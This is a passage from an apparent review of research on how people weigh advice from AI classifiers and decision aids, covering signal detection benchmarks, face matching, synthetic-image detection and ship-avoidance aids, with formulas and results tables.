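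Exaggerating the classifier's confidence worked because people were using its advice too little, even though the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for people alone. The exaggeration also kept the advice in the same order, so more confident advice was still more likely to be right. In Lee and See's terms, it kept the resolution and raised only the overall level. The same exaggeration should do harm if the classifier is less accurate than its users. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that it misleads people and don't recommend it for practical use.

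### How advice changes people's confidence in their answers

Advice can also change how sure people are of their final answer, which matters if they use that feeling to decide whether to ask a colleague or look again. Taudien, Fügener and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, asked 458 people to sort 100 pictures into ten categories and rate their certainty from 1 to 4. One group worked alone, a second saw the label of a classifier that was 77% accurate, and a third also saw how certain the classifier was, on the same four-point scale. Their regression gives these average ratings:

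| | No advice | Label only | Label and classifier's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's answer was right | 3.52 | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Person's answer was wrong | 2.96 | 3.23 | 2.88 |
| Difference | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Seeing only the classifier's label made people more certain of their answers, and the increase was more than twice as large for wrong answers as for right ones. Their certainty therefore became a worse guide to whether they needed to check. Showing the classifier's certainty reversed this, mostly by making people less sure of their wrong answers.

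The label also raised people's certainty more on difficult pictures, meaning those that more people in the group without advice got wrong. Showing the classifier's certainty removed most of this extra increase.

People don't necessarily make better decisions when their confidence better matches their accuracy. Taudien and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Fügener and others in which people shown the classifier's certainty accepted its labels less often overall, even when the labels were right. A display that lowers people's confidence in wrong answers may also make them doubt good advice.

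### Reluctance to be seen taking advice

People may also reject advice because they worry about how accepting it would look. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) showed 220 people noisy images from the two highest noise levels of the set built by Steyvers and colleagues. Participants chose a category for each image and could then switch to the label given by a classifier they knew was right 85% of the time. They could earn a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct.

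Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won. Half of them also knew that the researcher on the call would review how often they had switched to the classifier's label and compare this with the average. The review did not affect their pay, and they would probably never meet the researcher again.

Participants who didn't expect a review classified 47% of images correctly on their own and 81% after seeing the advice. When the classifier disagreed with them, they switched 79% of the time. Expecting a review lowered the switching rate by 7 percentage points and final accuracy by 2.7 points. Almog calculates that the answers people kept because they expected a review were right only about a quarter of the time. Participants who expected a review didn't compensate by working harder, since their initial answers were not significantly slower or more accurate.

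The pictures were so unclear that most unaided answers were wrong, and participants knew how accurate the classifier was. Self-doubt should therefore have made them accept nearly all of its labels. Even without a review, they rejected about a fifth of the labels that contradicted their own answers, and would have done better to accept them all. The experiment can't show whether embarrassment matters more on hard images than on easy ones, because it included no easy ones.

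The effect also appeared in paid work. In a field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers for a similar image-sorting job, with the chance of a better-paid second contract. Some knew that their evaluator would see how often they changed their answers to match the classifier's. These workers switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for workers whose switching stayed private, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. The workers knew that evaluators had instructions to judge them only on how accurate they would be if rehired.

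Workers mainly feared that heavy use of advice would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgement, and they had some reason to. Almog rehired some of them to evaluate other workers and paid them according to the accuracy of the worker they chose. These evaluators marked a worker down slightly more for accepting three extra recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

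## Abstract signal detection tasks: acceptance compared with the best possible

Almog's participants should have accepted every label, because the classifier was far more accurate than they were. When a person and an aid are closer in ability, the best policy is somewhere between copying the aid and ignoring it. Psychologists calculate that policy for abstract tasks, such as deciding whether a patch of dots is mostly orange or mostly blue. In these tasks they can set the aid's hit and false-alarm rates exactly and measure how well each person does alone.

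### The best rule for a yes-or-no aid

Robinson and Sorkin (1985) described a person with an aid as using two criteria, a low one when the aid reports a target and a high one when it doesn't. Signal detection theory gives the best position for each.

Let x be the strength of the person's evidence on one trial, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two normal curves. On average, x is +d′/2 when there is a target and −d′/2 when there isn't. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is with a target than without one. The natural logarithm of this ratio is d′ × x for the person's own evidence and log(H / F) for an alarm, where H is the aid's hit rate and F is its false-alarm rate.

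Suppose that half of the trials contain a target, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that the person's errors are independent of the aid's. The two logarithms then simply add up, and the best answer after an alarm is "target present" whenever

d′ × x + log(H / F) > 0

Dividing by d′ gives the best criterion after an alarm:

c = −log(H / F) / d′

When the aid reports no target, (1 − H) / (1 − F) takes the place of H / F.

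An aid with 93% hits and 7% false alarms is about 13.3 times as likely to give an alarm when a target is present as when it is absent. The best shift in a person's criterion is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 2.59, divided by their d′. A person with a d′ of 2 should therefore lower their criterion by about 1.3 units after an alarm and raise it by 1.3 when there is none. If the task gets harder and their d′ falls to 1, the best shift doubles to 2.6 units.

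Meyer and Kuchar (2020) point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that the best adjustment, measured in odds, depends only on the aid. With this aid, a person should overrule an alarm only if their own evidence is more than 13 to 1 against a target. Difficulty changes how often they have evidence that strong. When the aid raises a false alarm, a person with a d′ of 2 has such evidence 38% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time for a person with a d′ of 1.

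The table shows what several policies would achieve with this aid, calculated from the same assumptions.

| Policy | Right answers, easier task (d′ = 2) | Right answers, harder task (d′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 84% | 69% |
| Toss a coin whenever you disagree with the aid | 89% | 81% |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | 92% | 91% |
| Always follow the aid | 93% | 93% |
| Shift the criterion by the best amount | 95% | 93% |

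On the harder task, the best rule is hardly better than copying the aid. A person using this rule would accept 99.8% of the advice, compared with 96% on the easier task.

If targets are rare or one error is worse than the other, both criteria move, but the distance between them stays the same. The shift after an alarm can also differ in size from the shift when there is no alarm. In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1, and the aid raises alarms readily. The person should then lower their criterion by 0.6 units after an alarm and raise it by 1.0 when there is none, because an alarm from such an aid is weaker evidence than the absence of one.

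### Shifting the right way, but too little

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how close people come to this rule. Participants sorted random-dot images by their more common colour, which is hard when it covers only about 52% of the image. Before each image appeared, an aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer. The experimenters told participants how accurate the aid was and gave them feedback after every trial. Across three experiments, the 108 participants were right on about 84% of images alone and 90% with the aid, less than the 93% they would have scored by copying it.

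The researchers compared the participants' sensitivity (d′) with the predictions of seven models of how two judges might combine their answers. With the aid, participants' d′ was 0.69 lower than it would have been with the best criterion shifts, and 0.29 lower than if they had always followed whichever was better, themselves or the aid. Probability matching, in which a person follows the aid as often as the aid is right, predicted their d′ most closely, overestimating it by 0.11. Settling each disagreement with a coin toss would have given a d′ 0.27 lower than theirs.

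Participants probably weren't matching probabilities, though, because that would have produced far larger differences between their answers after the aid's two labels. They moved their criterion in the right direction after each label, but only by 0.54 and 0.60 units, about half the optimal shift of 1.19. Bartlett and McCarley call this a suboptimal contingent criterion strategy, and later papers call it a "sluggish" contingent cutoff.

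In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. Using that number well would have raised participants' sensitivity further, but they did no better with it than without it. Giving points for correct answers also made no clear difference.

People adjust too little to other information as well. In many experiments without an aid, they moved their criterion less than they should have when targets became more or less common, or when the payoffs changed. Meyer and Kuchar review this work and find that people also adjust too little in most studies of aided detection. But people sometimes rely on an aid too much. In some experiments, they kept responding to an aid's signals even when those signals carried no information. In another, participants listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue. When the cue was very accurate, they seem to have listened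 less carefully and given the cue more weight, although they could still detect the sound better than the cue did.

In one study in the review that bears directly on difficulty, Botzer, Meyer and Parmet (2013) asked people to find faulty items by their pattern of light and dark areas, and lowered the contrast to make the work more effortful. This didn't change how strongly people responded to the aid's cues. Whether it should have depends on how the response is measured. In odds, the response should stay the same at any level of difficulty, but in units of evidence it should grow if the lower contrast made people less able to tell faulty items from intact ones.

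### Rival accounts of the shortfall

A person could also reach the same poor result by deferring to the aid at random when they disagree, regardless of the evidence. Suppose the aid says "blue" but the image looks clearly orange to the person. Someone with a sluggish cutoff will probably overrule the aid, but would defer if the image looked only slightly orange. Someone who defers at random is equally likely to defer in both cases.

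Bartlett and McCarley found that both accounts fitted their data almost equally well, but they tentatively preferred the sluggish cutoff. The random deference model fitted best when each person's rate of deferring could fall anywhere from never to always, whereas under the cutoff model people consistently shifted their cutoffs too little. The noisy-image experiments by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also count against purely random deference, because people switched to the classifier's label more often when they were unsure of their own.

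Changing the difficulty of the task should help to separate the two accounts, because it changes how often people have strong evidence of their own. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, ran two experiments of this kind. Participants saw numerical readings and judged whether they came from a "signal" or a "noise" state. For one group of participants, the two states had average readings that made them harder to tell apart. (*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), the preprint, instead describes a difference in how widely the readings varied. Both methods change how much the two sets of readings overlap.)

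The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people choose at random on each trial between using a shifted cutoff and deferring to the aid. This complicates the idea of a single sluggish shift, because a person who copies the aid on some trials and gives it too little weight on the rest can look, on average, like someone who always gives it moderate weight. The two would need different training. Telling the first to trust the aid more might only lead them to copy it more often, including when they can see that it is wrong.

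Random deference also falls further short of the best possible accuracy as the task gets harder. In the table above, a person who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin is 6 percentage points below the best possible accuracy on the easier task and 12 points below it on the harder one.

Performance came closest to this coin-toss policy in a simulated search for knives in baggage X-rays. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports three experiments with an aid that was again right 93% of the time. The researchers varied whether the aid's answer came before or after the image, how certain the target was, and how common knives were. None of these changes made much difference, and participants used the aid even less efficiently than people do in abstract tasks.

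A match with the coin-toss model doesn't mean that people decided at random, and neither does the match with probability matching in the colour task. Searching for a knife also differs from judging a colour. Someone who has found a knife is nearly certain, while someone who hasn't can't easily tell whether the bag is safe or they looked in the wrong place. When they haven't found one, the aid's alarm deserves a lot of weight, but reporting a knife they can't see may feel like a mistake. Certified screeners who ignore alarms for hidden bombs may also be reluctant to report something they can't see.

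### Harder tasks and better aids

Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, tested whether people use an aid less efficiently when the task is harder or the aid is better. The 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without an aid, and task difficulty and aid reliability varied between groups. The supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, explains the benchmark, which uses people's unaided d′ to work out the best criterion after each of the aid's answers, and then the hit and false-alarm rates those criteria would produce.

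Every group fell short of the benchmark, and by the most when the task was hardest and when the aid was most reliable. As a result, participants missed a substantial share of the correct answers they could have given. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues conclude that people should rely more on an aid when it improves or when their own task becomes harder, but fail to do so.

Both results could come from people who hardly change their behaviour as the task gets harder. Suppose someone always shifts their criterion by 0.6 units, about as much as in the colour task. With the 93% aid, their accuracy would be about 2 points below that of the best rule at a d′ of 2, and more than 9 points below it at a d′ of 1. If they instead always made half of the best shift, the gap would be about 2 points on both tasks. A shortfall that grows with difficulty therefore suggests that people don't enlarge their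 shift in proportion to what the harder task requires, though they might still enlarge it somewhat.

Reliability has a similar effect. For a person with a d′ of 2, the best shift is 0.2 units with an aid that is right 60% of the time, 0.9 with an 85% aid and 1.6 with a 96% aid. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, tested these three levels and found that people came closest to the best possible performance with the worst aid. The best policy with a very poor aid is to ignore it, so people's general tendency to give aids too little weight did less harm there, even though they were no better at using the aid.

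When a task is hard or an aid is good, the aid is much better than the person. Meyer and Kuchar calculated how much performance is lost by giving an aid the wrong weight, at different ratios of the aid's sensitivity to the user's. Neglecting a weak aid loses almost nothing because the user could have gained little from it, but someone who neglects an aid three times as sensitive as they are performs well below what the aid would achieve alone. A person and an aid gain most from working together when they are about equally good. If both have a d′ of 1, their best joint sensitivity is about 1.3, but if the aid's d′ is 2, the joint figure is only about 2.06.

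Each participant in the 2025 experiment worked at a single level of difficulty, so they couldn't compare hard trials with easy ones. People who see both may notice that they are struggling and turn to the aid, as they seem to have done when Schwark and colleagues announced which letter searches would be hard. The shortfall on hard items might therefore be smaller in a job that mixes easy and hard ones.

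### When acceptance rises but not enough

When a task gets harder, people can accept more advice but fall further short of the amount they should accept. In the table's invented example, a user with the 93% aid increases their shift from 0.6 to 1.0 units when the task gets harder.

| | Easier task (d′ = 2) | Harder task (d′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's criterion shift | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Best shift | 1.3 | 2.6 |
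| Advice the user accepts | 90% | 92% |
| Advice accepted under the best rule | 96% | 99.8% |
| Right answers | 92% | 89% |
| Right answers under the best rule | 95% | 93% |

This user depends more on the aid when the task is hard, but also makes worse use of it. The common claim that people accept advice more readily on hard trials is therefore compatible with the finding that they underuse aids most on hard tasks. Their greater acceptance on hard trials is also no reason to warn them against overreliance there, because with an aid this good they should accept more advice than they do.

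If the user had kept the shift at 0.6 units, acceptance would have dropped from 90% to 84%. They would have given the aid the same weight as before, but their own evidence would have contradicted it more often. So a fall in acceptance on hard trials doesn't necessarily mean people have lost trust in the aid.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a way to separate two reasons for poor results, which are taking too little advice and failing to tell good advice from bad. Let P be the person's accuracy alone and A the aid's accuracy. When the aid contradicts the person, let h be the share of its correct advice that the person accepts and f the share of its incorrect advice. Their accuracy together is

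P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − f) + (1 − P) × A × h

The first term covers trials on which the user and the aid are both right. The other two cover disagreements, where the user either keeps a correct answer or switches to one. In the example above, the aid correctly contradicts the user on 15% of trials in the easier task and wrongly contradicts them on 6%. In the harder task, the figures are 29% and 5%, so accepting correct advice matters about six times as much as resisting incorrect advice. A user who can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice should therefore accept all of it.

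Experimenters don't always treat such people as sensible. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 36 students to sort easy and difficult shapes into circles and ellipses, with aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time. The aid influenced people more on the difficult shapes. But before the analysis, the researchers removed four participants who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes that the better aid had mislabelled, because this suggested they weren't really doing the task.

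It could also mean that they were using the aid well. Under the best possible rule, a person with a d′ of 1 should follow an aid that is right 82% of the time so closely that they would answer correctly on only about 15% of the trials where the aid is wrong. Anyone who scored below about 81% without the aid would fail the researchers' test if they followed this rule perfectly. If some of the excluded students were following it, the experiment underestimates how much people depend on a good aid when the task is hard.

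Zhang and colleagues report that participants used the aid more on the letter searches that Schwark and colleagues announced as hard, regardless of how hard the search really was. But participants relied more on their own abilities when these trials also carried a higher reward. Under the best rule, a higher reward for a correct answer shouldn't change how much weight the aid deserves, as long as it applies equally to trials with and without a target. People may feel that they should make important decisions themselves.

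### What the best rule assumes people know

To follow the rule exactly, a person would have to know the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, how common targets are, and their own sensitivity. They would also have to judge the strength of their own evidence on each trial. Bartlett and McCarley are not surprised that people don't reach the even higher standard for an aid that reports the strength of its evidence. To reach it, people would also need to know how the aid's evidence is distributed and calculate a weighted average on every trial.

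Ignorance doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Participants in the colour task could have scored 93% by copying the aid, and needed to know only that it was more accurate than they were. The instructions gave the aid's accuracy, and participants could estimate their own from the feedback. However, the instructions also told them that they were free to disagree with the aid and should use their own best judgement. Participants might have thought that copying the aid was wrong in an experiment on judging colours.

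Giving people more of the necessary information hasn't helped much either. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tried to improve performance by changing how the aid expressed its answers. According to Bartlett, the formats included confidence ratings, verbal descriptions and likelihood ratios. The best rule requires a likelihood ratio, yet people used the aid inefficiently in every format. People seem to be better at combining their judgement with another person's. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people worked together much more efficiently than people did with an aid, so a general inability to combine two opinions doesn't explain the inefficiency.

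An aid can also do more of the calculation itself. In the experiment reported in *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, participants identified signals from several readings, and some kinds of signal were more common than others. An aid that combined the readings with these base rates optimally moved people's criteria closer to the best position. This task differed from checking a single yes-or-no answer against one's own impression, but the result suggests that people benefit when they have less to work out.

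Meyer and Kuchar list several assumptions behind the benchmark that may fail outside the laboratory. One is that an alarm doesn't change how well people can see the target. They cite an experiment in which alarms may have changed this, possibly because participants looked more carefully after one. Another is that the person's information is independent of the aid's once we know whether there is a target. Heavy blur or clutter can mislead both at once. The aid's agreement is then weaker evidence than the formula assumes, and the best possible performance is lower than the benchmark.

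The aid's reliability may also differ between easy and hard items, in which case the rule should use its reliability for each kind of item. Suppose an aid is right on 93% of images overall, but on 99% of the easy ones and 87% of the hard ones. A person whose d′ is 2 on the easy images and 1 on the hard ones should shift their criterion by 2.3 units on the easy images and 1.9 on the hard ones. They should then accept nearly all of the advice on easy images and about 98% on hard ones, so their acceptance should be only slightly lower on hard images.

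## Face matching and fake-image detection: when the system's accuracy is uncertain

To give an aid's advice the right weight, people need to know how accurate the aid is. A border officer comparing a traveller with a passport photo often doesn't know this, and neither does someone using an online tool to check whether a picture is AI-generated. They also rarely find out whether their own answer was right. They can judge the aid only by what others tell them about it, how often it agrees with them, and what they can see in the image.

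Matching strangers' faces is difficult. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, cite error rates of 10–20% under ideal conditions, even among people who match faces professionally.

### What agreement reveals about an aid

Suppose that there are two possible answers, "same person" and "different people". Let P be the person's accuracy alone and A the aid's accuracy. If their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so the share of pairs on which they agree is

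P × A + (1 − P) × (1 − A)

| | Agreement with an aid that is right 93% of the time | Agreement with an aid that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person right 90% of the time alone | 84% | 66% |
| Person right 60% of the time alone | 59% | 54% |
| Person guessing | 50% | 50% |

Over 48 pairs, the first person would disagree with the better aid about 7 times and with the worse one about 16 times, a difference that is easy to notice. The second person would disagree with the better aid about 20 times and with the worse one about 22 times, a difference that could easily be chance. So blur hides individual errors and also makes good and poor aids agree with the viewer about equally often. A viewer who uses agreement to measure accuracy will also underrate a good aid, because someone who is right 60% of the time agrees with even a perfect aid on only 60% of pairs.

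People seem to notice how accurate an aid is when they can do the task themselves. Kokje's group describes an experiment by Carragher and Hancock (2023) with two face-matching systems of very different accuracy. Participants relied more on the more accurate system, and those who didn't know the accuracy rates did about as well as those who did.

### Stating a false accuracy

Kokje and colleagues tested the effect of an AI system's stated accuracy separately from that of its real accuracy. In their first experiment, 94 people, mostly students in Germany, judged 192 pairs of closely cropped black-and-white portraits. They judged one block of 48 pairs without help. In the other three blocks, they saw an AI system's verdicts, with a note that the system was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The researchers presented these as three different systems, but all the verdicts came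 from the same program, which was right about 93% of the time.

Because there were only two answers, anyone who answered wrongly after wrong advice had accepted it. The researchers' regression implies these acceptance rates for a typical participant and pair:

| Stated accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 27% |
| 70% | 94% | 21% |
| Unknown | 95% | 20% |

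The differences between the accuracy statements were in the expected direction, but none was significant, whether the advice was right or wrong. Only 14 of the pairs had wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. Participants did significantly better with the advice than alone when the note gave the accuracy as 95% or "unknown", and the improvement narrowly missed significance when it gave 70% (p = 0.056). Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) write in their next paper, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, that the participants adjusted their reliance to the accuracy they had read, but these tests don't support so firm a conclusion.

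The notes may have had so little effect because participants noticed that the supposedly poor system agreed with them about as often as the supposedly good one. A system that was really 70% accurate would have made about 14 errors in a block, but this one made three or four. Many of the pairs must also have been fairly easy, since 30 of the 94 participants scored higher than the AI in the block without advice.

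Vohra's honours thesis offers small-scale evidence that people accept too little advice even when they know how accurate the system is. The students had read beforehand that the system was 95% accurate, and Vohra excluded anyone who couldn't recall that figure at the end. Advice raised their accuracy from 87% to 92%, but they could have reached 95% by copying the system. Both groups judged the same faces, so the thesis can't show how people use advice on pairs that really are harder. Students' ratings of the task's difficulty weren't significantly related to how much they relied on the system (r = −0.16).

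### Rare mismatches and similarity scores

A correct figure for overall accuracy can also mislead when one answer is rare, as at a border, where very few travellers present someone else's passport. In the second experiment of Kokje and colleagues' first paper, 78 people judged three blocks of 40 face pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different people. They didn't know these percentages or the system's accuracy.

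The system was wrong on three pairs in each block, so it was always 92.5% accurate. But the design implies that its "different" verdicts were much less reliable in the 5% block, where one of three was right, than in the balanced block, where 18 of 19 were. As with alarms for bombs in baggage, an officer would need to know how often the warnings are right, and can't tell this from the overall accuracy.

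In the balanced block, a typical participant accepted about 92% of the right advice and 29% of the wrong advice. When mismatches were rare, participants were more inclined to answer "same", but neither their accuracy nor the effect of wrong advice changed significantly. This is weak evidence that the frequency of mismatches doesn't matter, because the block with 5% mismatches had only two mismatched pairs, one with wrong advice. The researchers also didn't rotate the pairs between blocks, so a single pair of unusually similar strangers could have changed the result.

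The third experiment, with 75 people, showed participants a percentage for how similar the two faces were, along with the verdict, on half of the 160 pairs. The score raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and only on pairs where the advice was correct. According to the regression, participants accepted about 36% of the wrong verdicts with the score and 30% without it, but the difference was not significant.

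Seeing the score made participants more certain of their answers. Kokje and colleagues suggest that it increased trust in the system whether or not the verdict was right. The score could have helped people spot errors, since most of the system's wrong verdicts had scores close to the cut-off between "same" and "different".

### Showing the advice later

Kokje and colleagues then tested whether people would reject more wrong advice if they had to look at the faces first. Participants knew that the system could be wrong but not how often. The system was again right on 92.5% of pairs. The best-performing 10% of participants earned a bonus.

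In one experiment, 80 people saw the system's verdict automatically on half of the pairs and could request it on the rest. They requested it 27% of the time and then followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way.

In another study, 77 people always saw the system's verdict but had to request the similarity score for half of the pairs. They requested it for 12% of pairs when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they seem to have doubted some of the wrong verdicts. They agreed with the system less after asking. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people request a verdict when they are undecided and a score when they doubt the verdict.

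In the last experiment, 86 people did one block without advice and one with the verdict beside the faces. In a third, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The paper's figures give these results, with the first column showing people's initial answers in the third block:

| | Before advice | Verdict beside the faces | Verdict only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
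| Agreed with the system when it was right | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| Agreed with the system when it was wrong | 26% | 28% | 38% |
| Right answers | 88% | 92% | 93% |

People's answers matched 26% of the system's wrong verdicts before they had seen any of them, and only slightly more when the verdict appeared beside the faces. So most of the apparent acceptance of wrong advice here was probably mistakes that people would have made anyway. The pairs the system got wrong were also hard for people. Both papers nevertheless treat the drop in performance after wrong advice as a sign of overreliance.

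Answering before seeing the system's verdict made people agree with more of its wrong verdicts. When participants had already made the same mistake as the system, its verdict did not alert them to the error, and some who had been right switched to the wrong answer. When the system contradicted them, participants switched to its verdict 59% of the time if it was right and 16% if it was wrong. The paper concludes that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, but this holds only without the pairs on which the person and the system made the same mistake. All the figures for wrong advice are rough because each person saw only three pairs with wrong advice per block.

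If people and software make the same mistake, for example because a photograph is blurred, their agreement will look like confirmation and the software will seem more accurate than it is.

### Advice on faces that may be synthetic

A computer-generated face can be hard to identify as synthetic even when the image is perfectly sharp. Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. They chose faces that 64% to 84% of people in an earlier study had classified correctly. Each face came with a prediction that the researchers had made up, and half of these predictions were wrong. The researchers told some participants that the predictions came from an AI and told the others that they came from humans.

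Participants agreed with 76% of the right predictions and 43% of the wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it more when it was useful, but people who ignored it would have produced almost the same gap. In the earlier study, people working without guidance were right about 67% of the time on such faces. At that rate, they would have agreed with 67% of the right predictions and 33% of the wrong ones by coincidence.

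| | Expected if people ignored the guidance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right guidance | 67% | 76% |
| Agreed with wrong guidance | 33% | 43% |
| Selectivity | 34 points | 33 points |
| Right answers | 67% | 66% |

The guidance seems to have raised agreement by about 10 points whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if participants gave it some weight but couldn't tell which predictions to believe. The comparison is rough because the experiment had no group without guidance and the 67% comes from other people.

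Participants who thought the guidance came from an AI didn't follow it significantly more than those who thought it came from humans. In the AI group, those with more favourable attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. People who reported always using the guidance were right 62% of the time, compared with 70% for those who reported ignoring it. Those who always used it agreed with the same number of right predictions as those who ignored it, but with more of the wrong ones. But people chose how much to use the guidance, so those who always used it may have been less skilled to begin with.

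Pearson and colleagues suggest that people relied on the guidance for the faces they found difficult, but did not test this. Farooq and de Vreese (2025) came closer to testing it in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*. Their 292 British participants each saw ten images of the kind that spreads as political disinformation, half of them AI-generated. One group saw realistic-looking images, and the other saw less realistic ones. Participants had ten seconds to look at each image. They judged whether it was AI-generated and rated their confidence. They then saw a real detection tool's verdict and could change their answer.

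Participants were less confident about the realistic AI-generated images and identified 54% of them as AI-generated, compared with 67% of the less realistic ones. After seeing the tool's result, participants shown realistic images changed their answers 41% of the time, compared with 34% for those shown less realistic images. Each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale lowered the odds of changing an answer by about 18%.

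As in the noisy-image experiments, people may have changed more answers on the realistic AI-generated images only because the tool contradicted them more often. It was always right, and people made more mistakes on those images. The result may therefore not be further evidence that people accept more advice on hard images. The analysis also seems to treat the 2,920 decisions as independent, although each person made ten of them and saw only one level of realism. Because the tool was never wrong, the experiment can't show whether realism makes people worse at rejecting wrong verdicts.

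### Disclosing the true accuracy

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of disclosing an AI's accuracy, using written material instead of images. They gave 545 people transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants read five transcripts and picked a contestant in each, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, and half of the participants were told how many before deciding whether to switch.

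| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Effect of advice on accuracy, hidden | Effect of advice on accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | about 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

When the advisers' accuracy was hidden, people switched to the worst adviser about as often as to the best. They had almost no way to tell the two apart, because their own answers were right about 35% of the time, barely better than guessing among three contestants. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have agreed with the worst adviser on about 33% of transcripts and with the best on about 34%.

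With no other evidence, people seem to have relied on their existing beliefs about AI. On average they expected it to be right on three of the five transcripts, whichever version they had. Disclosure therefore reduced switching to the two poorer advisers' answers but had little effect for the best adviser, which was about as good as people had assumed. Disclosure may have worked here, when the notes in the face-matching experiment had no clear effect, because it corrected a mistaken belief that participants couldn't check for themselves.

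Even with disclosure, people didn't use the advice perfectly. With the worst adviser, participants still switched on 14% of transcripts, although they knew it was right less often than a random guess. The disclosed figure was unusually informative because it described the adviser's accuracy on the same five transcripts they were judging. A manufacturer can usually state only how accurate a system was on other images, which may have been much clearer.

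### When accuracy drops without warning

A stated accuracy figure goes out of date if the system gets worse. Peters and Scharlau (2025) studied such a decline in *Interacting with fallible AI*, giving 131 people advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some participants sorted abstract coloured shapes by rules they didn't know, and others judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real or fake. Everyone first did the task alone. In a second session they had advice, which became much less accurate partway through. Participants rated their trust and distrust repeatedly, on separate scales from 1 to 7.

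After the decline, trust rose and distrust fell, contrary to what the researchers expected. They had also told half of the participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, which made performance worse. General scepticism doesn't help people tell right advice from wrong, so it can easily lead them to reject good advice.

The reason trust rose is less clear. The aid gave poor advice in only one phase, so people may have been responding to the improvement afterwards. They may also have missed much of the decline. If an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, someone who is right 90% of the time alone will go from disagreeing with it on about 4 of 20 images to disagreeing on 10. Someone who is right 60% of the time will go from about 8 to 10, and could easily attribute the increase to a few difficult images.

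People would learn of such a decline from feedback, but only after accepting some bad advice. Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann (2018) in which participants first had a round of entirely correct advice, with feedback on their answers. They came to rely on the advice more, and then made more errors when some of it was wrong. Their trust was reasonable given the advice they had seen in the first round, but it was no longer justified once the advice became less accurate.

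### What people can still use when the image is unclear

When an image is unclear, people can't see the classifier's errors, so agreeing with it tells them much less about its accuracy. They can still learn from feedback, which probably helped people in the noisy-image experiments to favour the more accurate classifiers. They can also read a stated accuracy, but it may no longer be true for unclear images. Kokje and colleagues note that even the best face recognition systems struggle with poorly lit or low-quality photographs.

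Suppose a system is right on 99% of clear photographs and 75% of blurred ones, and one photograph in ten is blurred. Its overall accuracy is almost 97%. An officer who knows only this figure will trust the system far too much on blurred photographs, where the errors are also hardest to see. A separate figure for blurred photographs would be much more useful.

Officers can get feedback only if someone knows the right answer, which is rare at a real border. But an agency could mix in test pairs whose identities it knows, much as airports insert images of simulated threats, and tell officers afterwards how they and the system did. The test pairs would have to include enough blurred photographs to show how much less accurate the system is on them. Over 20 blurred pairs, the system in this example would make about five errors, while an officer going by its overall accuracy would expect one at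 most.

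## Ship-avoidance and ship-detection aids: when harder problems lower acceptance

Feedback should help people learn where an aid fails. In the ship-steering experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, participants got a score after every trial, and they accepted less of their aid's advice on hard problems, where it made more mistakes. Patton let people switch an aid on or off while they looked for a hostile ship, and they tended to use it more when the task was harder, even though it also did worse on harder problems. A drop in an aid's accuracy therefore isn't enough to make people use it less.

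### Steering clear of another ship

In the experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, participants steered a simulated ship that was usually about to collide with another. After 16 seconds, the aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Participants then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a wide or narrow turn to either side. They scored points for keeping the ships far apart, staying close to their original course, and following the rule of turning right to pass behind the other ship.

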